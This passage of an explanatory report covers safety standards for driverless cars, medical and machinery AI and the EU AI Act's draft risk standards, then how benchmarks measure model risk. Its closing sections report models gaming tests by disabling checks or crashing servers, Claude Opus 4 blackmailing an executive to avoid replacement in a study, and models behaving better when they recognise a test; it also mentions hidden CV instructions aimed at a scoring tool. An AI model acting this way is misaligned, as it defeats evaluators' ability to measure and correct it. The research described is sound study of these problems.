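UL 4600, a 2020 American standard for autonomous products, brings this work together in a safety case. The maker claims that the car's risk to pedestrians is acceptable, breaks the claim into smaller ones and attaches evidence for each, such as the hardware analysis and the results of the scenario search. An independent assessor then looks for gaps, using long lists of things engineers tend to forget. After release, the maker has to track whether its assumptions hold, for example by counting how often the car detects a pedestrian later than assumed.

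None of the four documents limits how many pedestrians a car may fail to detect, so two carmakers could follow all of them and still accept different levels of risk. However, an assessor who moved from one company to the other would know which analyses to expect and could compare them, which is hard to do with two AI developers' threat models.

### Medical devices

ISO 14971 applies to every kind of medical device, from thermometers to pacemakers. The manufacturer starts with the device's intended use and foreseeable misuse, then traces how each hazard could lead to harm. Take software that looks for bleeding in brain scans and moves urgent cases to the front of the radiologist's queue (the figures are again invented):

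| Step | Example |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The software marks a scan that shows a bleed as not urgent |
| Sequence of events | The hospital buys a new scanner, and its images differ from those the software learned from |
| Hazardous situation | A patient with a bleed waits in the ordinary queue |
| Harm | Brain damage from late treatment |

The manufacturer estimates the chance of the hazardous situation and the chance that it leads to harm. Suppose the hospital sees 1,000 patients with bleeds a year. If the software misses 4% of them and the delay harms one in ten of those, four patients are injured each year.

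The manufacturer compares this risk with its own acceptance criteria and reduces it in a fixed order. It tries a safer design first, such as retraining the model on images from the new scanner. It then adds protective measures, such as a check that rejects images from unfamiliar equipment, and uses warnings and staff training last. If the remaining risk is still too high, the manufacturer may weigh it against the medical benefit. The benefit is large here because without the software all 1,000 patients would wait in the ordinary queue. After the product goes on sale, the manufacturer keeps collecting information and reopens the analysis if necessary. The European draft on AI risk management borrows much of this process.

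AAMI 34971 applies the ISO 14971 process to machine learning. The Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI) and BSI published it jointly in 2023 (Barbella, 2023). It grew out of a 2022 report that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had recognised as suitable for meeting device requirements, the first guidance on AI to gain that status. Pat Baird, co-chair of AAMI's committee, told TechNation that the committee had modelled the guidance on an existing section about laboratory tests so that people who knew ISO 14971 would find it easy to use.

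The guidance adds things to look for at each step. A machine-learning model can get worse when a hospital changes its scanner, which doesn't usually happen with a conventional device. Staff may also start to trust the software too much, so that a radiologist only glances at scans it marked as not urgent.

In June 2026, ISO published an international successor, ISO/TS 24971-2. *Medical device manufacturers working with machine learning finally have an ISO-level companion* (2026), a review by the testing and certification organisation NSF, considers the table of hazards the most useful part of the specification. The table's 15 rows cover subjects such as data quality, bias and overtrust, and link each hazard to harm and possible controls. Under the specification, manufacturers should also decide in advance what will trigger retraining and when to return to an earlier version.

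NSF's main complaint is that the specification lists what manufacturers should worry about but rarely explains how to measure it. For example, it mentions thresholds for detecting a model's decline but doesn't develop them. Manufacturers must therefore work out the thresholds themselves. The brain-scan software normally misses about three bleeds a month. If the manufacturer sets an alarm at seven, it will go off by chance about once every year and a half, but if the miss rate doubles, it will go off in only about half of the months. A lower threshold would catch the problem sooner but cause more false alarms. The specification doesn't settle which threshold to use, so two manufacturers could reasonably choose different ones.

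The specification's published scope also excludes devices that use large language models or generative AI (ISO, 2026). NSF finds this boundary hard to draw, because a manufacturer can restrict a language model to a few fixed labels so that it behaves much like an ordinary classifier. But NSF also notes that the guidance assumes a limited range of outputs, a correct answer to compare them with and testable pass marks. The brain-scan software fits all three assumptions, since a radiologist eventually reads every scan and finds the missed bleeds, but the pharmacy chatbot fits none of them well. Even if a regulator classed the chatbot as a medical device, its maker would have ISO 14971 but not the new AI guidance.

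### Machinery and control systems

Factories have long relied on functional safety, the part of safety that depends on a control system doing the right thing, such as stopping a robot arm when someone steps too close. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), known as TR 5469, describes three ways in which AI can enter the picture:

- AI performs the safety function. A model watches the camera and stops the arm when it detects a person.
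- A conventional safety function guards equipment that AI controls. A model moves the arm, but a light beam cuts the power if anyone breaks it.
- AI helps to develop the safety function. An engineer uses a model to write the code that connects the light beam to the power switch.

The light beam is the easiest to analyse. Engineers don't need to know anything about the model to calculate how often the beam and switch will fail, and the calculation still holds after a model update. But the safeguard only works if the beam can detect the danger and stopping is safe. A robot arm can usually stop at once, but a car that stops suddenly in the fast lane creates a new hazard.

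If the model itself performs the safety function, the engineer has to show that it is reliable enough. TR 5469 sorts AI technologies into three classes for this purpose. Class I technologies can meet existing functional safety standards, class II technologies need additional methods, and nobody has yet identified sufficient methods for class III. A small model with a few inputs might be in class I, while a large general-purpose model would be hard to place outside class III.

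TR 5469 is only guidance, but Nemko, a certification company, describes it as a foundation for the ISO/IEC TS 22440 series, which is meant to set requirements. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, Part 1 will contain requirements for the same three arrangements, for use alongside existing functional safety standards. Part 3 will give examples. BSI says the series will apply to all types of AI unless a passage specifies otherwise, with particular detail on machine learning. The series is still unfinished, and the latest step listed for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* is the close of comments on a committee draft on 11 April 2026. For now, machinery makers have a common way to describe the problem but no finished AI requirements to test against.

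### What 271 million miles can show

For driverless taxis, the two numbers missing from the AI Incident Database are available: how much people use them and what share of harms gets reported. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet, publishes the distance its cars have driven without a human driver: 271.3 million miles through June 2026. US rules also require it to report every crash in which someone alleges an injury or an airbag goes off. Dividing crashes by miles gives a rate, which Waymo compares with the rate for human drivers in the same areas:

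| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

Over the whole distance, Waymo's rate comes to about 182 injury crashes, whereas human drivers would have had about 1,023.

Most of the work went into making the comparison fair. Waymo counts all injury crashes regardless of fault, including those that hurt only people outside its car. The human figures come from police reports and cover passenger vehicles on the same types of road. Waymo weights the human crash rate by where its own cars drive, because some parts of a city are more dangerous than others. It also raises the human injury rate to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that are not reported to the police. This last adjustment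 is large and rests on a national estimate, but without it Waymo's rate would still be 74% lower than the human rate of about 2.56.

Waymo did the analysis itself, which is a reason for caution, but outsiders can check it. The company publishes its crash list and mileage, and its methods have appeared in peer-reviewed journals. IIHS, an insurers' research group, also did its own study, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, which covered about 50 million driverless miles and counted crashes serious enough to report to the police. It found 1.28 such crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). IIHS also had crash reports from Waymo's competitors Cruise and Zoox, but couldn't calculate their crash rates because only Waymo's mileage was available.

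The 82% reduction is an average. The reduction ranges from 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco. Intersection crashes fell by 96%, but rear-end crashes fell by only 48%. The figures also combine all of Waymo's software versions, so a recent version could be worse than the average without changing it much.

The human benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers, so the result doesn't show that Waymo drives better than a sober, attentive person. The result also partly reflects Waymo's newer cars, although Waymo cites an insurance study that compared its cars with recent models and still found 90% fewer injury claims. Waymo doesn't give a separate result for deaths, because even 271 million miles are too few for statistical significance.

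### Closed freeway lanes

On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Three of them had driven into a construction closure on 5 November, and the next day another had tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. The department called the operations an "imminent hazard" (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in its other markets.

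Waymo and its regulators already knew that its cars could drive into freeway construction zones. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, describes 13 such cases in April and May. In Phoenix, six cars drove past ramp-closure signs. Near San Francisco, seven drove between cones into closed lanes because the software gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. Waymo restricted freeway driving, updated the software on 3,871 vehicles and began resuming freeway service on 25 June.

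*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that closed-lane incidents recurred, with eight between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. The new recall covers 4,488 vehicles, and Waymo is still working on a permanent fix.

The 82% figure didn't reflect this risk because it covers only surface streets; Waymo had driven too few freeway miles for a comparison. Including freeways wouldn't have helped much, because Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the autumn incidents. A car that drives past road workers at speed without hitting anyone adds miles but no crashes to the calculation, so it slightly improves the average. In ISO 21448's terms, the closed lanes were a triggering condition. Engineers can only find such conditions by looking at individual incidents, including those in which nobody was hurt.

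The ban shows that the June repair was not enough, but not that Waymo's cars are more dangerous than human drivers on freeways. People also drive into closed lanes, and the incident counts come without a human rate to compare them with. Waymo may have a similar problem with school buses. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that federal investigators are examining whether a software update failed to stop the company's cars from passing buses with flashing red lights. Most of the violations happened after the update.

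Waymo's internal safety committee met within a day of the main spring incidents, and the regulator could act in November without waiting for someone to be hurt. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that Waymo must show that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency scenes before they can return to the state's freeways.

### Could general-purpose models borrow these rules?

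The case for borrowing them is better than it may first appear. ISO 14971 already covers products as different as thermometers and pacemakers, so a common process doesn't require similar products. A safety case can contain any kind of evidence. And a developer that runs a model on its own servers can replace it overnight, which is faster than most recalls. But these industries also rely on conditions that a general-purpose model mostly doesn't meet:

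| Condition | Driverless taxi | Brain-scan software | General-purpose model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defined use | Certain roads in certain cities | One finding on one type of scan | Almost any task |
| Measurable exposure | Miles | Scans | Conversations, which differ too much to count as one unit |
| Visible failures | Sensors record crashes | A radiologist reads the scan later | The developer may never hear of the harm |
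| Regulator with power to withdraw it | Can ban it from roads or oversee a recall | Can order a recall | Depends on the country and the use; downloaded copies stay in circulation |

The lack of a defined use causes the most trouble. Waymo could remove the freeway hazard by keeping its cars off freeways, and could check compliance against a map. A developer could similarly forbid its model to give advice about medicines, but another model or filter would have to recognise every such question, and it might miss one that describes the tablets only by their colour. Someone would then have to measure the restriction's own error rate.

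Exposure data would help with common harms, such as bad advice about painkillers, but much less with the rare and severe harms that people worry about most with the most capable models, such as help with a biological weapon. Waymo's 271 million miles are still too few to draw a conclusion about deaths, and a model that has never contributed to a catastrophe in a billion conversations might still do so when a determined person tries. Aviation and nuclear power set numerical limits for very rare accidents, but their engineers can estimate the risk from the known failure rates of parts. Some users also work hard to get past a model's safeguards, whereas few pedestrians try to stop a car from detecting them.

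Like the hazard-analysis techniques, the rules transfer better to products than to the models inside them. The pharmacy could follow an example in TR 5469, in which a conventional safety function guards an AI system. If customers chose their medicines from a menu, an ordinary database of drug interactions could block any answer that approved a dangerous combination, whichever model had written it. A tester could check the database entry by entry, and a model update wouldn't invalidate the result. The chatbot would answer fewer kinds of question, and customers whose medicines weren't on the menu would have to ask a pharmacist.

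## How does the European draft standard turn a legal duty into a procedure?

Makers of cars and medical devices already had shared methods of risk analysis when machine learning arrived, but companies that sell software for sorting job applications did not. The EU's AI Act will require these companies to have a method. Article 9 sets out what they must achieve, and the draft standard *AI Risk Management* (prEN 18228) is meant to show how. Its steps come mostly from product safety and work better for risks of injury than for risks to fundamental rights, such as the right not to suffer discrimination.

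### What Article 9 requires

Article 9 applies to providers of high-risk AI systems, broadly the companies that develop a system and sell it under their own name. Software that filters job applications is on the Act's list of high-risk uses. Throughout the system's life, the provider has to:

- identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights
- estimate and evaluate those risks, in intended use and in foreseeable misuse
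- look for further risks in the data it collects after the sale
- take measures against the risks it finds

The provider must test the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that it has set beforehand. The risk left over from each hazard, and from all of them together, must be "judged to be acceptable". Article 9 doesn't specify the metrics, the thresholds or what counts as acceptable. It covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or by giving users information.

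EU product laws often set aims like these and leave the methods to standards. Companies don't have to follow the standards, but those that do gain a legal advantage called the presumption of conformity. Under the European Commission's request to the standards bodies, if a high-risk system conforms to a harmonised standard cited in the EU's Official Journal, authorities must presume that it meets the requirements in Articles 9 to 15 that the standard covers. An authority that suspects such a system of breaking the law has to show what is wrong with it, whereas a provider that used its own method has to justify that method first.

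A published standard brings this advantage only once it is cited. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission reviews the substance of each published standard and submits it for citation only if it accurately reflects the law. If the Commission later removes the citation, the presumption ends.

### How much of the draft is public

The draft is 71 pages long, and DIN (2026) sells the German and English version from €173.40. BSI's *BS EN 18228 AI Risk Management* page has an option to read the draft and comment on it. The free text contains the introduction, the scope and most of the definitions, and breaks off in the middle of defining "acceptable risk". It gives only the headings and page numbers for the annexes and for clauses 4 to 12, which contain the requirements.

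The headings show the order of the steps but not how strict each one is. In the example below, the company, its figures and the way it carries out each step are invented.

### Setting the criteria first

A small company sells employers a tool that scores CVs, and recruiters read only the CVs that score above a cut-off. The tool handles 100,000 applications a year, half of them from women. It has learned from past hiring decisions to mark people down for gaps between jobs, but the company doesn't know this yet.

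Before it looks for hazards, the company needs criteria for acceptable risk. The draft has about four pages on setting them, with separate processes for the risk that remains from individual hazards and for the overall risk. It requires the criteria to be objective but doesn't specify any acceptable levels. The company could reasonably choose either of these:

- Women's pass rate must be at least 80% of men's. This is a rule of thumb from US employment law.
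- Among equally qualified applicants, the pass rates of those with and without a gap between jobs must be within one percentage point of each other.

Suppose the tool passes 20% of applicants without a gap and 12% of equally qualified applicants with one. Gaps appear in 9% of women's CVs and 3% of men's. The overall pass rates are then:

women: 91% × 20% + 9% × 12% = 19.28%

men: 97% × 20% + 3% × 12% = 19.76%

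Women's pass rate is about 98% of men's, so the tool easily meets the 80% criterion. It fails the other criterion by a wide margin, because the difference is eight points. Two companies could follow the same steps, analyse the same tool and reach opposite conclusions, as the two pharmacy chains did under ISO/IEC 42001.

The draft limits this freedom in one respect. It defines acceptable risk as the level accepted in a given context "based on the current values of society", so a company can't just write down what it is willing to tolerate. A note recommends consultation to take different views into account when setting the criteria, and Annex D covers the evidence behind those criteria. But Annex D is only one page long, and employers, trade unions and applicants will probably disagree about what society's values are.

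### From a gap in a CV to a rejection

The company next describes what the tool is for. Under the Act's definition, which the draft repeats, the intended purpose includes what the company says in its advertising. If the company promises on its website to "find your next manager", the analysis has to cover senior jobs, even if the manual mentions only warehouse staff.

It then lists foreseeable misuse, which can be deliberate or accidental and can involve other AI systems. An employer might use the scores to decide which staff to make redundant. An applicant might hide instructions to the tool in white text on her CV, or have a chatbot rewrite the CV in a style that the tool scores highly.

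After recording the tool's relevant characteristics, such as the data that it learned from, the company looks for hazards. The draft uses a chain of four terms:

| Term | Example |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The tool gives lower scores to people with gaps between jobs |
| Risk scenario | An employer advertises an accounting job, and its recruiter reads only the CVs above the cut-off |
| Hazardous situation | The tool scores the CV of an accountant who took two years off to look after a baby |
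| Harm | Nobody reads her application, although she is as well qualified as those who passed |

Annex A of the draft gives five pages of examples of such chains. If the examples include recruitment, an assessor who had never thought about parental leave might still find this hazard. That would be more useful than the general list of risk sources in ISO/IEC 42001, which would point the same assessor to "machine learning".

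The company now estimates the risk. Of the 50,000 women who apply, 4,500 have a gap. The tool passes 12% of them instead of 20%, so 360 women a year miss the chance to have a recruiter read their CV. If the company hires one in ten of the applicants recruiters consider, it would have hired 36 of these women.

A company that counted only material losses would record 36 harms. Under the draft, interference with a right is harm even without any loss. If the scoring amounts to unlawful sex discrimination, all 360 cases therefore count as harms, including that of the woman who finds a better job a week later.

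Under the draft's definition, risk also depends on whether people can avoid the harm. These women can't, since they don't know how the tool scores them. Some may also belong to a vulnerable group, which the draft defines to include people who depend on an AI system's decisions for their livelihood and people who have recently lost a job.

To evaluate the risk, the company compares its estimate with the criteria. If it chose the one-point limit, it has to reduce the risk.

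### Testing and control

The company can test this hazard with pairs of CVs that differ only in the gap. Removing two years of work to create the gap also removes two years of experience, so the tester can, for example, lengthen another job by the same amount.

With 10,000 pairs, the company can measure the difference in pass rates to within about half a percentage point. A computer can do this in an afternoon, because the tool produces a score and nobody has to mark the answers. The pharmacy needed about 670 hours of a pharmacist's time to measure its chatbot's error rate. Another laboratory could repeat the CV test with the same pairs and get the same result, so this part of the analysis could become almost as routine as testing a kettle. But the test finds only the bias that someone thought to look for, so the company would need new pairs for foreign degrees, for unusual names and for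 people who mention a disability.

The draft also has a clause on testing in real-world conditions, which here could mean trying the tool on an employer's actual vacancies. The applicants might then have to give informed consent, but people who badly want a job may not feel free to refuse.

The draft's "hierarchy of risk control" corresponds to the order in Article 9, which is close to the one for medical devices: a safer design first, then protective measures, along with information and, where appropriate, training. For example:

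1. It retrains the tool without employment dates. The difference in pass rates falls from eight points to two, because the tool can still infer some gaps from other details, such as the year of a degree. This leaves 90 women a year.
2. It has recruiters read every CV that has a gap and falls just below the cut-off. If this rescues 80% of the women still affected, 18 remain, and the difference is 0.4 points.
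3. It tells employers not to raise the cut-off without repeating the test. The company doesn't count on any further reduction from this.

The company then has to check that each measure works and that the measures create no new risks. For instance, sending CVs with gaps to a recruiter draws attention to the gaps, and a recruiter who dislikes them may reject the applicants anyway. The test with paired CVs wouldn't detect that, because it covers only the software.

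Once every hazard meets its own limit, the company evaluates the overall residual risk. Ten hazards that each affect 18 people may be unacceptable together, especially if several fall on the same people, such as mothers with foreign degrees. A discriminatory rejection and a leaked home address also have no obvious common unit, which makes them hard to add together. The draft has a separate process for the overall criteria, but the freely available text doesn't show whether that process deals with this problem.

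In the last steps, the company reviews the whole process and collects information after the sale. The company sees scores, but only employers know whom they interviewed and hired, and rejected applicants rarely learn why they were rejected. Unless employers share their results, the company may never find out whether recruiters really rescue 80% of the women still affected.

### Can a company accept a risk to a right?

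In the company's analysis, 18 women a year are still rejected, a number the criterion allows. Meeting the criterion would be enough for a kettle. But if these rejections are unlawful, each of the 18 women may have a legal claim, and the company could not defend itself by showing that the tool treated the other 99,982 applicants properly.

The legal scholar Karen Yeung and others object to managing rights in this way. Safety engineers assess how likely a harm is and how severe it would be, whereas lawyers ask whether someone interfered with a right and, if so, whether the law allowed it. An unjustified interference is unlawful even if it was unlikely to happen, and for many rights an interference is justified only if it has a legitimate aim and goes no further than necessary.

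The objection is also that the people who bear the risk may not be the ones who benefit. ISO 14971 lets a manufacturer weigh a device's remaining risk against its medical benefit, and the patient who bears the risk usually gets the benefit too. With the CV tool, the employer saves time while the rejected applicant bears the harm. The European draft's headings include no step for weighing benefits against risks, which may be deliberate.

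Scoring can hide such differences. In a worked matrix for a system called LoanLens, MediaLaws (2025) gives each right in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights one mark for the intensity of the harm and another for the effort needed to repair it. Human dignity gets 10 for intensity and 2 for effort, which average to a severity of 6. With likelihood at its lowest level, 1, the overall score is 6%. The right to property and the freedom to conduct a business get the same marks, although the Charter calls dignity inviolable and expressly allows the law to regulate the use of property. Averaging also lowers the score of an intense harm if it is easy to repair.

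The other side has a reasonable case. Article 9 of the Act lists fundamental rights alongside health and safety and requires an acceptable residual risk for all three. A company also has to decide which problem to investigate first, and it makes sense to start with the one that affects 360 people rather than the one that affects two. Neither a tool nor a human recruiter will treat every one of 100,000 applications correctly.

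The draft's main answer is in Annex C, which has five pages on fundamental rights. Only its headings are free to read, but they include "Variation in fundamental rights protection" and a part on setting criteria for interferences with rights. The definitions, which are public, suggest how this may work. They distinguish:

- absolute rights, which nobody may limit under any circumstances
- qualified rights, with which the law permits interference under certain conditions
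- privately enforceable rights, which companies and individuals, and not just the state, have an enhanced legal duty to protect

On this reading, a company couldn't set an acceptable number of interferences with an absolute right. For a qualified right, it would first have to ask whether the law permits the interference. EU law on indirect sex discrimination works in a similar way. A rule that disadvantages women can be lawful if it has a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it. An employer might be able to justify marking down a surgeon who hasn't operated for five years, but would find it much harder to justify marking down an accountant who took two years off.

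Annex C would meet much of the objection if it puts the legal question before the calculation. The company would then use probability to find interferences and decide which to fix first, but not to justify allowing the rest. However, putting the legal question first would also make the analysis harder to repeat. Two testers with the same pairs of CVs should get the same difference in pass rates, but lawyers may well disagree about whether that difference is justified, and a court may not settle the question for years.

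Severity is no easier to standardise. The draft's definition doesn't require a number. An earlier version apparently had a note listing what to consider when judging the severity of harm to rights, judging by the October 2025 draft of a related standard, EN 18286, which reproduces it. The list includes the nature and strength of the harm, how many people it affects, whether it can be remedied, and whether those at risk are under 18. The note is missing from the definition in the May 2026 draft, although the committee may have moved the list elsewhere.

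Some of these decisions arguably belong with elected governments. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, has proposed that the Commission use its power to write "common specifications" to cover concerns about safety and rights that the technical standards miss. The Act also requires a separate fundamental rights impact assessment, mainly from public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and certain lenders and insurers. *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (Mantelero, 2024) sets out the elements of a template for it. Most private employers that buy the CV tool wouldn't have to do this assessment, so the provider's own analysis matters more.

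### Why ISO/IEC 42001 was not enough

The CV company might already have a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, but the European standards bodies wrote a separate standard, EN 18286, for Article 17, the part of the Act on quality management. *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, by Adam Leon Smith, describes the standard as home-grown and intended to give a presumption of conformity with that article.

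ISO/IEC 42001 is a poor fit for the Act because it helps organisations pursue their own AI objectives and lets them choose what "risk" means, whereas the Act protects people from particular products. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence — Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2025), the October 2025 draft of EN 18286, defines quality as meeting the legal requirements and leaves out customers' expectations. It also separates the risk that the management system won't work from the risks that the AI system poses to people.

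Companies with an ISO/IEC 42001 system wouldn't have to start again. Several passages in the draft are adapted from that standard, and the one on documenting failures is identical. For the CV company, the draft added these duties, among others:

- *Legal strategy.* The company lists the legal requirements for its tool and documents how it meets each one. If it doesn't use a cited standard, it has to justify its own method with evidence.
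- *Reproducible tests.* It sets out the test conditions and fixes limits, or other verifiable measures, for accepting the results.
- *Suppliers.* It keeps bought-in components under the control of its quality system. This could be difficult if the tool runs on a large developer's general-purpose model, because a small customer has little influence over that developer.
- *Monitoring through customers.* If it can't detect problems without the employers' help, it puts the necessary monitoring into the instructions for use.

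The draft is less demanding about consultation. An annex advises companies to start talking to the people affected before design begins, and an example calls it "essential" to consult workers about recruitment tools. But the clause that the example illustrates says only that providers "should consider" consultation, so a company that considered it and decided against it could still conform.

The main limitation of EN 18286 is that it requires a risk management system but doesn't describe one. The October 2025 draft allows companies to use prEN 18228 for this, "in whole or in part". According to the draft's table of legal coverage, the presumption of conformity for this part of the quality system applies only if the company's risk management already complies with Article 9. So the company can't use EN 18286 to show that its limit of one percentage point was good enough.

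The two drafts also defined harm differently. The October 2025 text counted damage to property as harm in its own right, unlike the May 2026 risk draft. The committee may have corrected this in the published version of EN 18286.

### Where the two standards stand

CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* reports that EN 18286 was approved in June 2026, and its *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the standard's publication at the end of July. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation, records that the Commission's decision to cite the standard in the Official Journal took effect on 14 October.

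The risk management standard is well behind schedule. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reports that the committee finished its draft in December 2025 and sent it to the Commission before the public enquiry. The Serbian standards institute's record *naSRPS EN 18228:2026* (2026) lists a 12-week ballot from 7 May, which would have ended on 30 July. Germany's public consultation ran later, from 11 September to 11 November.

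| | prEN 18228, risk management | EN 18286, quality management |
|---|---|---|
| Enquiry opened | 7 May 2026 | 30 October 2025 |
| Result | None public | Approved in June 2026 |
| Publication | Planned for 30 March 2027 | July 2026 |
| Cited in the Official Journal | No | Since 14 October 2026 |

The text of prEN 18228 could still change. However, under the accelerated procedure in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), comments from the enquiry will wait for the next version if the members back the draft and the standards bodies skip the final vote. Some of the draft's requirements also rely on another unfinished standard, which covers logging, transparency and human oversight.

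The CV company has until December 2027 to comply, because the EU postponed the duties for recruitment tools. If it prepares now, it can follow a cited standard for most of its quality management. For the risk analysis, it can buy the draft and follow its steps, but doing so gives it no presumption of conformity with Article 9.

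## Can standard tests detect risk in a general-purpose model?

Standard tests can detect some dangerous abilities and many familiar kinds of failure, but they don't measure risk. They record what a model did on particular tasks under particular settings. An analyst still has to estimate how often people will use the model in ways that could do harm and how severe that harm would be. The paired-CV test was almost as routine as testing a kettle because the tool did one job and produced one number. A general-purpose model is harder to test because it does many jobs, mostly answers in free text, and can score tens of points higher or lower when the tester changes the settings.

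### Benchmarks, red teaming and uplift studies

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. It measures how well a model does those tasks, usually as a percentage, such as 80% of a set of biology questions answered correctly.

In a red-teaming exercise, people or other models try to make a system misbehave, for example by persuading it to write malicious software. The exercise produces a list of attacks that worked. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but finding none may only mean that the team ran out of time or ideas.

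A human-uplift study measures the difference in performance between people who have the model and people who have only the usual alternatives, such as an internet search. It is the closest of these tests to a risk estimate, but also the slowest and most expensive.

Benchmarks and uplift studies can give very different impressions of the same technology. By mid-2025, language models did well on biology benchmarks. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* describes a study from that summer that randomly assigned 153 novices to work with or without language models on laboratory tasks related to making a virus. Four of the 77 people with language models completed the whole core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet. Someone who had seen only the benchmark scores would probably have expected the first group to do clearly better.

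The trial doesn't show that the models were harmless. The group with language models did better on four of the five individual tasks, and the pooled estimate was a 1.4-fold increase in success, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Models have improved a great deal since then.

A benchmark score is only one input to a risk estimate, as in the cybercrime models described earlier. A new model might score 80% on a set of hacking tasks when the old one scored 40%. Expected damage could stay the same if criminals already have software that does those tasks, or rise tenfold if the model makes attacks possible for many people who couldn't attempt them before. The score would be the same in both cases, and it usually doesn't show whether the developer's safeguards would stop a criminal from using the ability.

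A benchmark may not measure the ability in its title. Researchers call the extent to which a test measures what it claims to measure "construct validity". *Measuring what Matters* (2025) recommends that benchmark designers define what they want to measure, measure only that, and justify why the benchmark measures it. For example, a multiple-choice exam on drug interactions names both medicines, but a pharmacy's customers may write "the white tablets from my doctor". A model could therefore pass the exam and still give them dangerous advice.

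### One model, many scores

A model's test score can depend heavily on how many attempts it gets. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Brown and colleagues tested a model on SWE-bench Lite, a standard collection of software bugs. The model fixed 15.9% of the bugs with one attempt at each and 56% with 250. If each attempt had a 15.9% chance of success on every bug, 250 attempts would have fixed practically all of them, so many of the unfixed bugs were probably beyond the model's ability.

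Which figure an analyst should use depends on the danger. A customer who asks about ibuprofen usually asks once. A criminal trying to break into a server can see whether an attack worked and try again. If each attempt has probability p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a model has a 2% chance of success on each attempt against a server, it has about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts. A report that the model "fails 98% of the time" would be correct but badly mislead the server's owner.

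Test results also depend on prompts and settings. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies from nine countries and the EU, lists many of them. They include the wording of the task, how long the model may reason, whether its safeguards are on, and which company's servers run it, since some hosts use compressed versions. Adjusting such settings to bring out what a model can do is called capability elicitation. A tester who skips it may report that a model lacks an ability that a clearer instruction would have revealed.

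Elicitation can also exaggerate a model's ability. If a tester tries 50 prompts on the same questions and reports the best score, that score is partly due to luck. The Network therefore advises testers to adjust prompts on one part of the data and calculate the final score on another part that they have not looked at.

Someone or something also has to mark the answers, and for free text this is often another language model. Suppose 1% of a chatbot's answers are dangerous. The marking model spots 90% of those but also wrongly flags 2% of the safe answers. The measured rate is then

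1% × 90% + 99% × 2% ≈ 2.9%,

nearly three times the true one. If a better marking model wrongly flags only 0.5% of safe answers, the measured rate drops to 1.4%, although the chatbot hasn't changed. The Network tells testers to check automatic marking against human judgements on a representative sample, which shows them how large this error is.

Models can also score points without doing the task as intended. Hamin and Edelman, who evaluate AI at NIST, used an AI tool to search the agency's past test logs for cheating and published the results in late 2025. On Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, some models looked up the solutions online. On SWE-bench Verified, a collection of software bugs, some switched off the checks that their code was failing. Models cheated successfully in 0.3% of logs or less on each benchmark. On an internal NIST benchmark, where models had to exploit a particular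 security flaw, they succeeded by simply crashing the server in at least 4.8% of logs.

These percentages are lower bounds, because the search may have missed some cases. For a benchmark that compares models' skill at exploiting flaws, the crashes are errors to remove. But a risk analyst should keep a record of them, because a model that can crash a server can do damage even if it did not earn its score in the intended way.

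### When a model recognises the test

A kettle heats up the same way in a laboratory as in a kitchen, but some products behave differently when tested. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software deliberately written to recognise an emissions test and cut pollution until it was over. A language model may also behave differently in tests, even if nobody intended it to.

In a 2025 experiment called *Agentic Misalignment*, Anthropic had its Claude Opus 4 model work as an email assistant at a fictional company, where it discovered that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. In one version, the researchers told the model to consider whether the situation was real. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it concluded that it was being tested.

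This doesn't prove that recognising the test caused the better behaviour. The runs weren't randomly assigned to the two groups, and the reasoning that led the model to suspect a test might have made blackmail less likely on its own. But the gap is large enough that testers can't assume a model behaves the same whether or not it suspects a test.

Running more trials doesn't help if a model recognises tests and behaves well in them. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of real uses, but recognises 95% of tests and always behaves well in those. Testers will measure a rate of about 0.25%, one-twentieth of the true rate, whether they run 1,000 trials or a million. The International Network asks testers to report any signs of recognition in the model's written reasoning, but warns that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it there. Researchers are still working on how to measure this unwritten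 recognition.

### Margins of error

Even a well-designed test has ordinary sampling error. Suppose a model answers 400 of 500 questions correctly, or 80%. If the questions are independent, the standard error is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 500) ≈ 1.8 percentage points,

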